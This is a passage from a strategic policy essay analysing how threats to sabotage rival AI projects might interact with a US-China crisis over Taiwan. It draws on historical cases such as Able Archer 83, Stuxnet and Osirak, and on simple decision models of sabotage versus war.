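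Finally, the two governments could trade concessions. Beijing might end an exercise early if Washington paused a training run and let observers check. This could work if each government valued what it gained more than what it gave up, and if officials already had a way to talk. They have started talking about AI. The day after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs, though China's account gave little detail. But satellites can confirm that ships have left, not that a training run has stopped, and the ships could return within days. Taipei would also have good reason to object to a deal about its security in which it had no say.

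In a fast-moving crisis, the two governments seem more likely to misread a threat or run out of responses than to agree on a trade. A trade takes time and a deliberate choice by both governments, while the other two outcomes can happen without anyone deciding to link the disputes.

### Keeping the disputes separate

Rival states often keep a dispute over one issue from disrupting their dealings on another. In May 1972, two weeks before a summit in Moscow, President Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbors and heavier bombing of the country, a Soviet ally. American attacks damaged Soviet ships and killed Soviet sailors. Leonid Brezhnev protested, but both leaders wanted arms agreements badly enough to go ahead with the summit, where they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim limit on nuclear missiles.

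China and the United States could do the same with AI if both were afraid enough of losing control of it. But Beijing considers Taiwan its own territory, whereas Moscow did not consider Vietnam part of the Soviet Union. Beijing has repeatedly interrupted unrelated talks over Taiwan. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China suspended climate talks with the United States and canceled several military ones. In July 2024, it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

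In both cases Beijing withdrew cooperation but did not attack anything connected with the other issue, which gives some support to the view that AI and Taiwan would stay separate. The cases also suggest that in a Taiwan crisis, Beijing might suspend the new AI dialogue and alert channel among its first steps, just when officials would most need them to explain that an act of sabotage concerned only AI.

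## Misreading an AI breakthrough during a mobilization

During a Taiwan crisis, a government might have to judge at the same time whether a rival was close to decisive AI and whether it was about to fight. Governments have watched ships and missiles for generations but have little practice judging progress inside an AI company. An error about one question could lead to an error about the other.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

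AI Frontiers argues that MAIM's proponents rely too heavily on compute, chips and data centers as signs of progress. Better algorithms, new model designs and ways of learning from less data may matter as much, and they leave few traces outside the company that develops them.

| Sign of progress | Can outsiders see it? | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers and power use | Mostly | A site may be serving customers, not training a model |
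| Chip purchases | Partly | A stockpile may be for ordinary cloud services |
| Released models | Yes | The company may have much stronger ones in-house |
| New algorithms and designs | Seldom, before publication | A rival could leap ahead on its existing hardware |
| Share of research done by AI | Hardly at all | Company statements may be vague or incomplete |

In AI Frontiers' example of a false alarm, Washington sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when Beijing is only preparing a nationwide cloud service. Washington could also miss a real breakthrough if it came from a new model design that American spies never heard about. A government that acts on weaker evidence will miss fewer breakthroughs but sabotage more harmless projects.

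AI Frontiers cites DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations in January 2025. The example is weaker than it looks, because R1 roughly caught up with American models but did not overtake them, and DeepSeek had published a detailed paper on the underlying model a month earlier. Washington may have been surprised mainly because few officials were paying attention.

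The critique is more persuasive about speed. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and each government would know this. Each might then expect the other to attack if it thinks a project is nearly finished, and so decide to attack first.

### The proponents' answer: spies and inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues would reply that a good spy can detect advances that satellites miss, since someone reading the researchers' messages could learn of a new algorithm within days. They also hope that AI systems will one day carry out inspections.

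AI Frontiers objects that those inspection tools don't exist yet, and that a spy who can monitor a project can usually steal from it too. American labs are also easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies reveal a lot by releasing their models openly.

In peacetime, espionage is a fairly strong answer to the critique. But during a mobilization, tighter security at AI companies would cut off spies' access just when their governments most wanted reports, and inspectors would probably go home. Officials would then judge a fast-moving technology from information that was weeks old.

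### METR's estimate as seen from Beijing

METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. A Chinese analyst could reasonably conclude that Anthropic was speeding up and that AI was probably the main cause.

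The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give values between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

Suppose Chinese analysts had expected a decisive American system in 24 months at the old pace. It would arrive in about 22 months at 1.1 times that pace, 13 at 1.9 times, and eight at 2.9 times. Beijing could put off a decision for a year if it had 22 months, but it would have to start preparing almost at once if it had eight.

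Public information would not settle the matter. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, so outsiders can detect a broad trend. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included.

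Company statements can also give outsiders the wrong impression. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed its early warning threshold. A Chinese official who had relied on the public version would probably trust the next one less.

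Beijing also could not tell whether the evidence Anthropic redacted was more alarming than the rest. Mowshowitz thinks METR was hinting at a stronger case than it could publish. Even so, the estimate mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so it gives Beijing little basis for concluding that Anthropic could soon threaten China's nuclear forces.

### The cryptography announcement as seen from Beijing

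On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Outsiders can easily check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code, as *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains, though subtler results need expert review. In December, Beijing had no code to run and could judge the claim only by the behavior of the people who had seen the evidence.

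Both companies moved their own switch to newer encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They would be unlikely to do that for publicity, which suggested that the weaknesses were real. Beijing could also conclude that American labs had unreleased models with unusual mathematical ability. It could compare the American discoveries with China's own. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that Chinese models helped find 63 weaknesses in proposed Chinese standards, 25 of them critical. But those standards were experimental, so the findings don't show that China could match the American discoveries.

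Beijing could not tell whether American intelligence agencies were able to read Chinese military messages. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public, but that would do little to reassure Chinese naval commanders. China's own standards include SM2, which uses elliptic curves, like much Western encryption. The announcement did not establish whether SM2 was safe.

Washington had also known for months. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the labs began private talks with the NSA in the summer. The labs had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Analysts in Beijing would see restraint in that request or wonder whether the NSA had taken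 over the work, depending on how suspicious they were.

Official statements added to the confusion. *What the NSA's Post-Quantum Encryption Warning Really Means* (Segal, 2026) notes that the NSA described a "significant threat" on December 2, while a joint statement from American agencies that day denied an "immediate and widespread threat". Segal thinks many people overreacted. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) says that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was. In China, the Shanghai news site The Paper put the denial in its headline, while Beijing Daily emphasized the need to stop AI from cracking encryption.

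If Chinese commanders feared during a crisis that Americans were reading their orders, they could switch to landlines and couriers. American listening stations would then pick up much less traffic. Navies also keep radio silence before surprise attacks, as Japan's did before Pearl Harbor, so the Americans could mistake a precaution against eavesdropping for preparation for war.

### How a mobilization distorts judgment

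When governments can't tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive or offensive, they tend to assume the worst. Sarah Kreps applies this familiar point to AI in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, and argues that the uncertain period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. She thinks fast progress could therefore be safer than slow progress, provided rivals can observe it. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that speed is also dangerous, because it leads companies to neglect safety. Neither remedy fits the two events of late 2026 well, because progress was fast but much of the important evidence was secret.

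Skilled analysts would be scarce. Participants in a 2025 roundtable, summarized in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), thought that the American government lacked the capacity to deal with more advanced AI and that common benchmarks were a poor guide to strategic risk. In a mobilization, agencies would reassign satellites and Chinese-speaking staff to watch ports and missile bases. A president might then have to rely on a month-old guess about Chinese AI, even while receiving detailed daily reports on Chinese ships.

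A halt in publishing would also look suspicious. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin, correctly, that they must be working on a bomb. But an AI company might stop publishing in a Taiwan crisis because it feared hackers, and observers abroad couldn't tell whether it was doing that or hiding a breakthrough.

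The fear that time was running out could make officials act on weaker evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example about red lines, that an American superintelligence would do China 100 units of harm, and that sabotaging it would cost 30, now taking all of that cost to be the risk of war. If the sabotage was sure to work, Beijing would need to think a breakthrough more than 30% likely before acting. But if it already thought war was 50% likely, half of that cost would fall on China whatever it did. If *L* is the harm from the breakthrough, *C* the cost of sabotage and *q* the chance of war anyway, the required probability is:

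*C*(1 − *q*) / *L*

With *q* at 0.5, this is 15%. Officials who put the chance of a breakthrough at 20% would wait in a calm period and attack in a crisis, without having learned anything new about AI. The formula leaves out the possibility that sabotage would make a coming war worse, which would be a reason to hold back.

A careful analyst in Beijing would also notice that the two fears partly conflict. If the United States were months from a decisive advantage, it would have good reason to avoid a war until then, so its carriers near Taiwan would more likely be there to discourage a blockade than to start a fight. Analysts who assume the worst tend to miss this because they examine each danger separately and then add them together.

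### Able Archer 83

In November 1983, NATO headquarters staff practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Relations were already tense. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner in September, and American missiles that could reach Soviet territory within minutes were about to arrive in West Germany.

Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise nuclear attack since 1981, in a program called RYaN. Its officers abroad watched for signs such as lights on late in government buildings. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, they had to report alarming signs even if they did not believe them. Moscow could therefore mistake reports produced by its own instructions for evidence of a threat.

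During the exercise, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed unusual activity and advised against raising the American alert level in response.

Historians and officials disagree about how close this came to war. A 1984 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not genuinely expect an attack. A 1990 review by the president's intelligence advisory board, declassified in 2015, gave a much more alarming assessment, saying that relations might have been on a "hair trigger". In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles used Soviet-bloc archives to argue that Moscow knew it was watching an exercise and that RYaN was far from a working warning system.

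Miles's account makes it seem unlikely that Moscow came close to a launch, though some Soviet forces did react. But the account is only somewhat reassuring about AI. Moscow had watched NATO exercises for decades and could compare this one with the others. No government has a similar record of how AI companies behave when a war seems close.

### Two weeks in April 2027

The following scenario is hypothetical. Neither government wants a war, and no company is about to build superintelligence.

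| Date | What happens, and why | What the other government suspects |
|---|---|---|
| April 5 | China sends 100 ships on an unannounced exercise, to warn Taipei | A blockade is starting |
| April 6 | An American AI company cuts outside connections and stops publishing, to keep out spies | The company is hiding a breakthrough |
| April 8 | Two American carriers sail toward Taiwan, to discourage a blockade | Washington is protecting the AI project until it is finished |
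| April 9 | Chinese forces move their orders to landlines, in case their encryption is weak | China is going quiet before an attack |
| April 11 | The Pentagon reserves commercial compute to plan Taiwan's defense | The final training run has begun |
| April 13 | China disperses its missile launchers, to protect them from a first strike | An invasion is days away |
| April 15 | A software bug ruins a training run at the AI company | China has begun its attack with sabotage |
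| April 16 | American forces in the Pacific go on higher alert, in case of attack | Washington is about to strike |

By April 18, both governments expect an attack within days. The crisis could have stopped at several points, and the governments would have needed a communication channel with each other at only some of them.

Before April 5, Beijing has a first chance to prevent a misreading by announcing the exercise and saying when it will end. A 2014 agreement lets the US and Chinese militaries notify each other of major activities but doesn't require them to.

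The next chance depends on the AI incident channel, which grew out of the talks that Trump and Xi agreed to in May 2026. On April 6, Washington could explain that American companies were tightening security because of the exercise. Beijing might well believe this, especially if the message came before the company went quiet. The channel would be harder to use on April 11. If Washington were honest, it would tell Beijing that the extra computing was for war planning, and Beijing could not verify that this was its only use.

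The two militaries can discuss the carriers and missile launchers over their hotlines. In October 2020, General Mark Milley, the top American military officer, called his Chinese counterpart after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, and assured him that none was coming. But either side can decline a call, as China's defense minister did in February 2023 after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

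On April 15, the most useful step would be to find the bug before the president decided how to respond, which engineers could do without contacting Beijing. Washington could also use the AI channel to ask about the failure, but Beijing would deny sabotage whether or not it was responsible. The final chance, on April 16, depends on an officer advising against a higher alert, as Perroots did.

If each of these five chances independently had a 50% probability of ending the crisis, all five would fail only about 3% of the time. If Beijing suspended contacts at the start and gave no notice of the exercise, only the engineers and the cautious officer would remain, and the probability of both failing would be 25%. The 50% figure is invented, but the example shows how much protection the two governments could lose by ending their contacts all at once.

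### Leaders might ignore AI altogether

A skeptic could object that Xi and the American president would hardly think about AI in those two weeks, because warships can sink one another within hours, while a training run might produce nothing useful for months. Their advisers would also disagree about whether superintelligence was possible, and few leaders would risk a war over an argument they could not follow.

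Stalin's response to the atomic bomb offers some support. Flyorov's warning and Soviet spies' reports helped persuade Moscow to start a nuclear project, but it remained small while the war against Germany took priority. Stalin ordered an all-out effort only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. If Chinese leaders behaved similarly, they would pay little attention to the company's silence on April 6 or the extra computing on April 11, and the scenario would become a more ordinary military crisis.

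This objection is fairly strong as a prediction about leaders, but others could take some of the dangerous steps without them. A company can cut its connections without asking the president, and a hacker about to lose access might act on old orders. American officials who cared nothing about superintelligence could still see a ruined training run as the first attack in a war, just as a network intrusion becomes more alarming when ships are gathering. Leaders would also find a threat to encryption much harder to ignore than superintelligence, and Xi would listen immediately to a general who told him that the Americans might be reading China's orders.

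## Whether sabotage threats could replace preventive war over Taiwan

The most hopeful claim for MAIM is that sabotage could replace war. A government that fears a rival's AI but can disable it has less reason to fight before the rival becomes too strong. By this logic, if Beijing could sabotage American AI, it would be less likely to attack Taiwan. Whether that is true depends on how well sabotage works and on what Beijing would have done without it.

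### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

War destroys lives and wealth, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) attributes some failures to do so to a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can make it keep the promise, so its rival may choose to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Military Strategy Magazine traces this motive for war back at least to the Peloponnesian War, which Thucydides blamed on Sparta's fear of Athens.

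Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that when power shifts slowly, the rising state can make enough concessions along the way to keep its rival satisfied. But if the shift is fast, the rival may expect to lose more than the rising state could offer today.

An intelligence recursion that took months would be an extreme case of a fast shift in power. Washington could promise never to use superintelligence against China's nuclear forces, but a later president could break that promise, and by then Beijing might be unable to respond. Beijing could use sabotage to slow the shift without relying on American promises or going to war.

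### When sabotage is worth more than war

Suppose a government rates its possible futures from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Fighting now is worth 0.3, falling behind is worth 0.1, and preserving the present balance of power is worth 0.5. Sabotage costs 0.05 and has a 20% chance of leading to war. Otherwise it preserves the balance with probability *s*, and the government falls behind if it fails. All of these figures are illustrative. The value of sabotage is:

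0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × [0.5*s* + 0.1(1 − *s*)] − 0.05 = 0.09 + 0.32*s*

If *s* is 0.6, sabotage is worth 0.28, slightly less than war. If *s* is 0.8, it is worth 0.35, so the government would choose it over war. The two options are equal when *s* is about 0.66, so sabotage has to be fairly reliable to replace a war.

This government would rather fight than fall behind, but many governments facing a nuclear-armed rival would not. If a more cautious government values war at 0 and the other figures stay the same, sabotage is worth 0.22 when *s* is 0.6 and 0.29 when *s* is 0.8. Both values are higher than the value of falling behind, so the cautious government would choose sabotage and accept a risk of war that it would otherwise have avoided.

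| Chance of war | Government that would otherwise fight | Government that would otherwise fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage is impossible | 100% | 0% |
| Sabotage is possible, *s* = 0.6 | 100% | 20% |
| Sabotage is possible, *s* = 0.8 | 20% | 20% |

When *s* is 0.6, sabotage prevents no wars and may cause one. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds a reason to expect cautious governments to try it. He notes that some attacks on AI would take very few resources, so an attacker has little reason to hold back even if the attack will probably fail.

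The example assumes that a government whose sabotage fails has lost its chance to fight. If it could still get 0.3 by fighting later, sabotage would be worth 0.35 even when *s* is 0.6, and a government that preferred war to falling behind would try sabotage first. The chance of war would then be 52%, because sabotage would lead directly to war 20% of the time and would fail without causing a war another 32% of the time, after which the government would fight. This is well below 100%, but much of the benefit comes from trying sabotage before a war that may happen anyway.

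Political scientists have reached the hopeful result with more careful models. Schram (2021), in *Hassling*, examines limited attacks that weaken a rising state, and finds that they can avert a preventive war when the rising state rules out a peaceful bargain. Schram's cases are Israel's 2007 strike on a Syrian reactor, American operations against Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. No war followed the Syrian strike, which both governments avoided discussing openly. Much larger wars followed in the other two cases, when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and Russia launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

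*Hassling as Money Burning* suggests another way that minor attacks could discourage a major one. If the minor attacks would continue after a war, the winner would gain less from it. Chinese leaders might be less eager to take Taiwan if they expected years of American sabotage afterward, though Washington would have to keep up the sabotage after the island fell.

### What a war over Taiwan would prevent

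Invading Taiwan would be a poor way to stop an American AI project, because American companies would keep their existing models and, by the earlier estimates, a compute lead of about six to one after a year. If Beijing wanted only to stop a nearly finished project, sabotaging it directly would make much more sense, and Beijing would have had little reason to invade anyway.

Beijing could have a better reason to invade early if it thought American AI would soon make Taiwan impossible to take. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks that the first country to use AGI on the battlefield might be able to seize "marginal territory" or stop another country from seizing it. He also guesses that AGI would favor defenders, because attackers have to expose themselves as they advance. A Chinese planner who expected the United States to have battlefield AGI by 2029 might want to invade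 in 2028, even though the invasion would do nothing to stop the AI.

Sabotage could remove that deadline by delaying American AI. But Beijing's claim to Taiwan would be as strong as before, and its military might use the extra time to prepare a better invasion.

The United States would have even less reason to start a war over Taiwan to stop Chinese AI, because its alternative to sabotage would be to strike data centers on the Chinese mainland. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash 2025) concludes that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. On current trends, the United States would hold that monopoly. If AGI also made American hackers much better, Washington could probably disable Chinese projects without using missiles. Sabotage would then replace an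 attack, but it would also confirm Beijing's worst fears about American AI, and Beijing might respond around Taiwan, where it is strongest.

Other research gives reasons to doubt that fear of AI would lead to war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect many leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was improving itself rapidly. They also expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Katzke and Futerman, cites a wargame in which countries that were losing the race to superintelligence regularly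 fought. Real leaders, though, might not believe that superintelligence is coming, as players in a wargame do.

### Whether AGI would end nuclear deterrence

How much a government should fear falling behind in the race to AGI depends largely on whether its nuclear weapons would still protect it. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the survival of nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds AGI first, because the winner will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and every country will be in danger if it doesn't, whoever wins.

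Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether nuclear weapons would be hard to disable, but they list several reasons why they might be. The weapons are fairly simple and not connected to networks that hackers could enter, and submarines can hide in deep, noisy water. Hackers might have more success against the systems that transmit launch orders.

A government that feared for its nuclear forces could also take dangerous precautions. It might let more officers order a launch, in case an enemy killed its leader. It might build a "dead hand" system that fires automatically unless someone regularly sends a signal to stop it. Sabotaging the AI projects of a country with such a system would be far more dangerous, because an attack that accidentally cut off the signal could start a nuclear war.

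Even if nuclear deterrence survives, Goldstein and Salib expect AGI to help a country win conventional wars over places that its rival does not consider vital. For example, they doubt that an American president could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Taiwan is different because Beijing considers it vital. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side with weaker conventional forces can still win if it cares more about the outcome. China could therefore pressure Washington over Taiwan even after losing the AI race, which gives it less reason to invade early.

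China could also respond to American AI by building more warheads and mobile launchers. This would be slow and expensive and would alarm Washington, but it might protect China without sabotage or war.

### Iran, from Stuxnet to the war of 2026

Iran's nuclear program offers the longest record of sabotage followed by war. In 2010, security researchers discovered Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. David Sanger reported in The New York Times in 2012 that one American aim was to dissuade Israel from bombing Iran. Washington brought Israel into the operation partly to convince it that sabotage was working. American officials estimated that the operation delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, though some experts were skeptical. Israel did not bomb Iran in those years, so this is some of the best evidence that sabotage can replace a military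 attack.

Diplomacy probably delayed Iran's nuclear program for longer. Iran agreed in 2015 to limit the program in return for sanctions relief, but Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually exceeded the limits. In July 2020, sabotage caused an explosion that wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz, and Iran started building a replacement inside a nearby mountain. Another attack cut the plant's power in April 2021. Within days Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to the roughly 90% usually used in weapons.

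In 12 days of bombing in June 2025, Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known working enrichment plants. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had planned to visit another plant, at Isfahan, on the day the bombing began, but never got there. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The nuclear program was only one cause of the longer war that began on February 28, 2026, which American officials also justified by citing Iran's missiles and other aims.

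Outsiders now know less about Iran's nuclear program than they did before the bombing. Iran has let no inspectors into the bombed sites since June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). In November, it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it faced military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It has also raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90% (Stephen N R, *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*).

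Sabotage may have helped postpone a war with Iran by up to 15 years, which would support the case for substitution, but it may also have made war more likely by leading Iran to build deeper underground and enrich uranium further. The timing of the 2025 attack also depended heavily on opportunity, because Israel had badly weakened Iran's air defenses and its ally Hezbollah the year before. Chinese leaders might likewise time an attack on Taiwan based mainly on whether they expected to win.

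AI differs from the Iranian case because delaying Iran's program left the United States and Israel far ahead of it, while a long delay to American AI could put China in the lead. The United States would then have its own reasons to sabotage or fight. Because the two countries are so close in AI, it would be very hard to disable just enough of one side's AI to preserve the balance.

### Osirak and the Chinese bomb

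On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor before it had started operating. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate. The strike removed a threat in the short term without causing a war, but Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it also led Iraq to begin a secret nuclear weapons program. Although the program had to take a slower technical route, a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

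Like Osirak, a large data center is easy to find and hard to protect, and destroying it would leave the researchers and their knowledge largely intact. The closest American equivalent to Iraq's response would be for Washington to take over a private company's AI project, move it to secret sites and give it a military purpose. China would then face a more dangerous project that it could see less clearly. But we can learn almost nothing from Osirak about how a nuclear power would retaliate.

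*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how the United States considered attacking China's nuclear program in 1963 and 1964. President Kennedy wanted to know whether Moscow would support or tolerate an attack, but Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev showed no interest. Taiwan was more willing. Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, visited Washington in September 1963 and discussed raids on the mainland, and Kennedy asked whether aircraft could deliver several hundred commandos to a nuclear site at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia.

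American analysts mistakenly thought Baotou had a reactor making plutonium. China's first bomb used enriched uranium from elsewhere, so even a successful raid on Baotou would not have stopped it. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack.

In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They agreed to consider striking its nuclear sites if the two countries were already fighting for other reasons. China tested its bomb the next month, and the United States came to accept it.

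Of the historical cases, this one most resembles a confrontation over AI, because the target was China and an attack could have started a major war. It supports the view that a war over Taiwan would lead to attacks on AI projects more readily than fear of AI would lead to war. It also suggests that a frightened government may accept a rival's new weapon instead of choosing between sabotage and war. But the American decision was easier than the one Beijing might face, because the United States remained far stronger than China after the test, whereas Chinese leaders might doubt they could ever recover from an American lead in superintelligence.

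### Whether sabotage would prevent war or prepare for it

Sabotage can make later sabotage less effective, since the victim learns from each attack what to protect. In the numerical example, a government that preferred war to falling behind would switch from sabotage to war if *s* fell from 0.8 to 0.65. An American company could cause a drop of that size by moving its work to better-protected sites after the first attack.

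Chinese sabotage could ease the commitment problem over AI but worsen the one over Taiwan by increasing Beijing's fear of losing its chance to take the island. If Washington discovered the sabotage, it might send Taiwan weapons faster or station more forces nearby. The sabotage would give China more time before American AI became dangerous, but the American response would leave it less time before Taiwan became too well defended to invade.

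Threatening sabotage would be safer than carrying it out if the threat persuaded Washington to slow down, but Beijing would find it hard to make the threat convincing. If Beijing revealed how its hackers could enter an American AI company, the company would shut them out, but if Beijing kept their access secret, Washington could not tell how vulnerable the company was and might decide Beijing was bluffing. Beijing might then have to carry out an attack to prove it could.

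Making American promises easier to believe would address the commitment problem more directly. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could commit itself not to exploit a decisive advantage in AI. It concludes that this would be difficult if rivals are confident that Washington would gain such an advantage and use it against them, but more promising if they are unsure. National pride might still get in the way, because leaders may be very reluctant to give up some of their country's autonomy even when global coordination requires it (*AI takeoff and nuclear war*).

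Preventing sabotage would take a stronger promise than preventing war. In the example, with *s* at 0.6, raising the value of falling behind from 0.1 to just over 0.3 would remove the reason to go to war. The government would still prefer sabotage until that value reached about 0.37.

The effect of sabotage on the overall risk of war would depend on how often Beijing used it when it would otherwise have stayed at peace. Suppose that in 100 possible futures, China attacks Taiwan in eight for reasons unrelated to AI, and in two because it fears American AI. If Beijing chose sabotage instead in those two, and each act had a 20% chance of causing war, the expected number of wars in those futures would fall from two to 0.4. But if Beijing also sabotaged American AI in ten of the futures that would have been peaceful, it would cause two more wars on average, raising the total from ten to 10.4. With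 these figures, sabotage reduces the risk only if Beijing uses it in fewer than eight of the otherwise peaceful futures.

The chance that sabotage leads to war matters just as much. If it were 5%, Beijing could use sabotage in up to 37 of the peaceful futures and the overall risk of war would still fall. A chance that low is easier to believe in a calm period, given how governments have usually responded to cyberattacks. During a mobilization around Taiwan, it could be 20% or higher. Sabotage is therefore most likely to replace war before a crisis begins, which is also when Beijing least needs a substitute.
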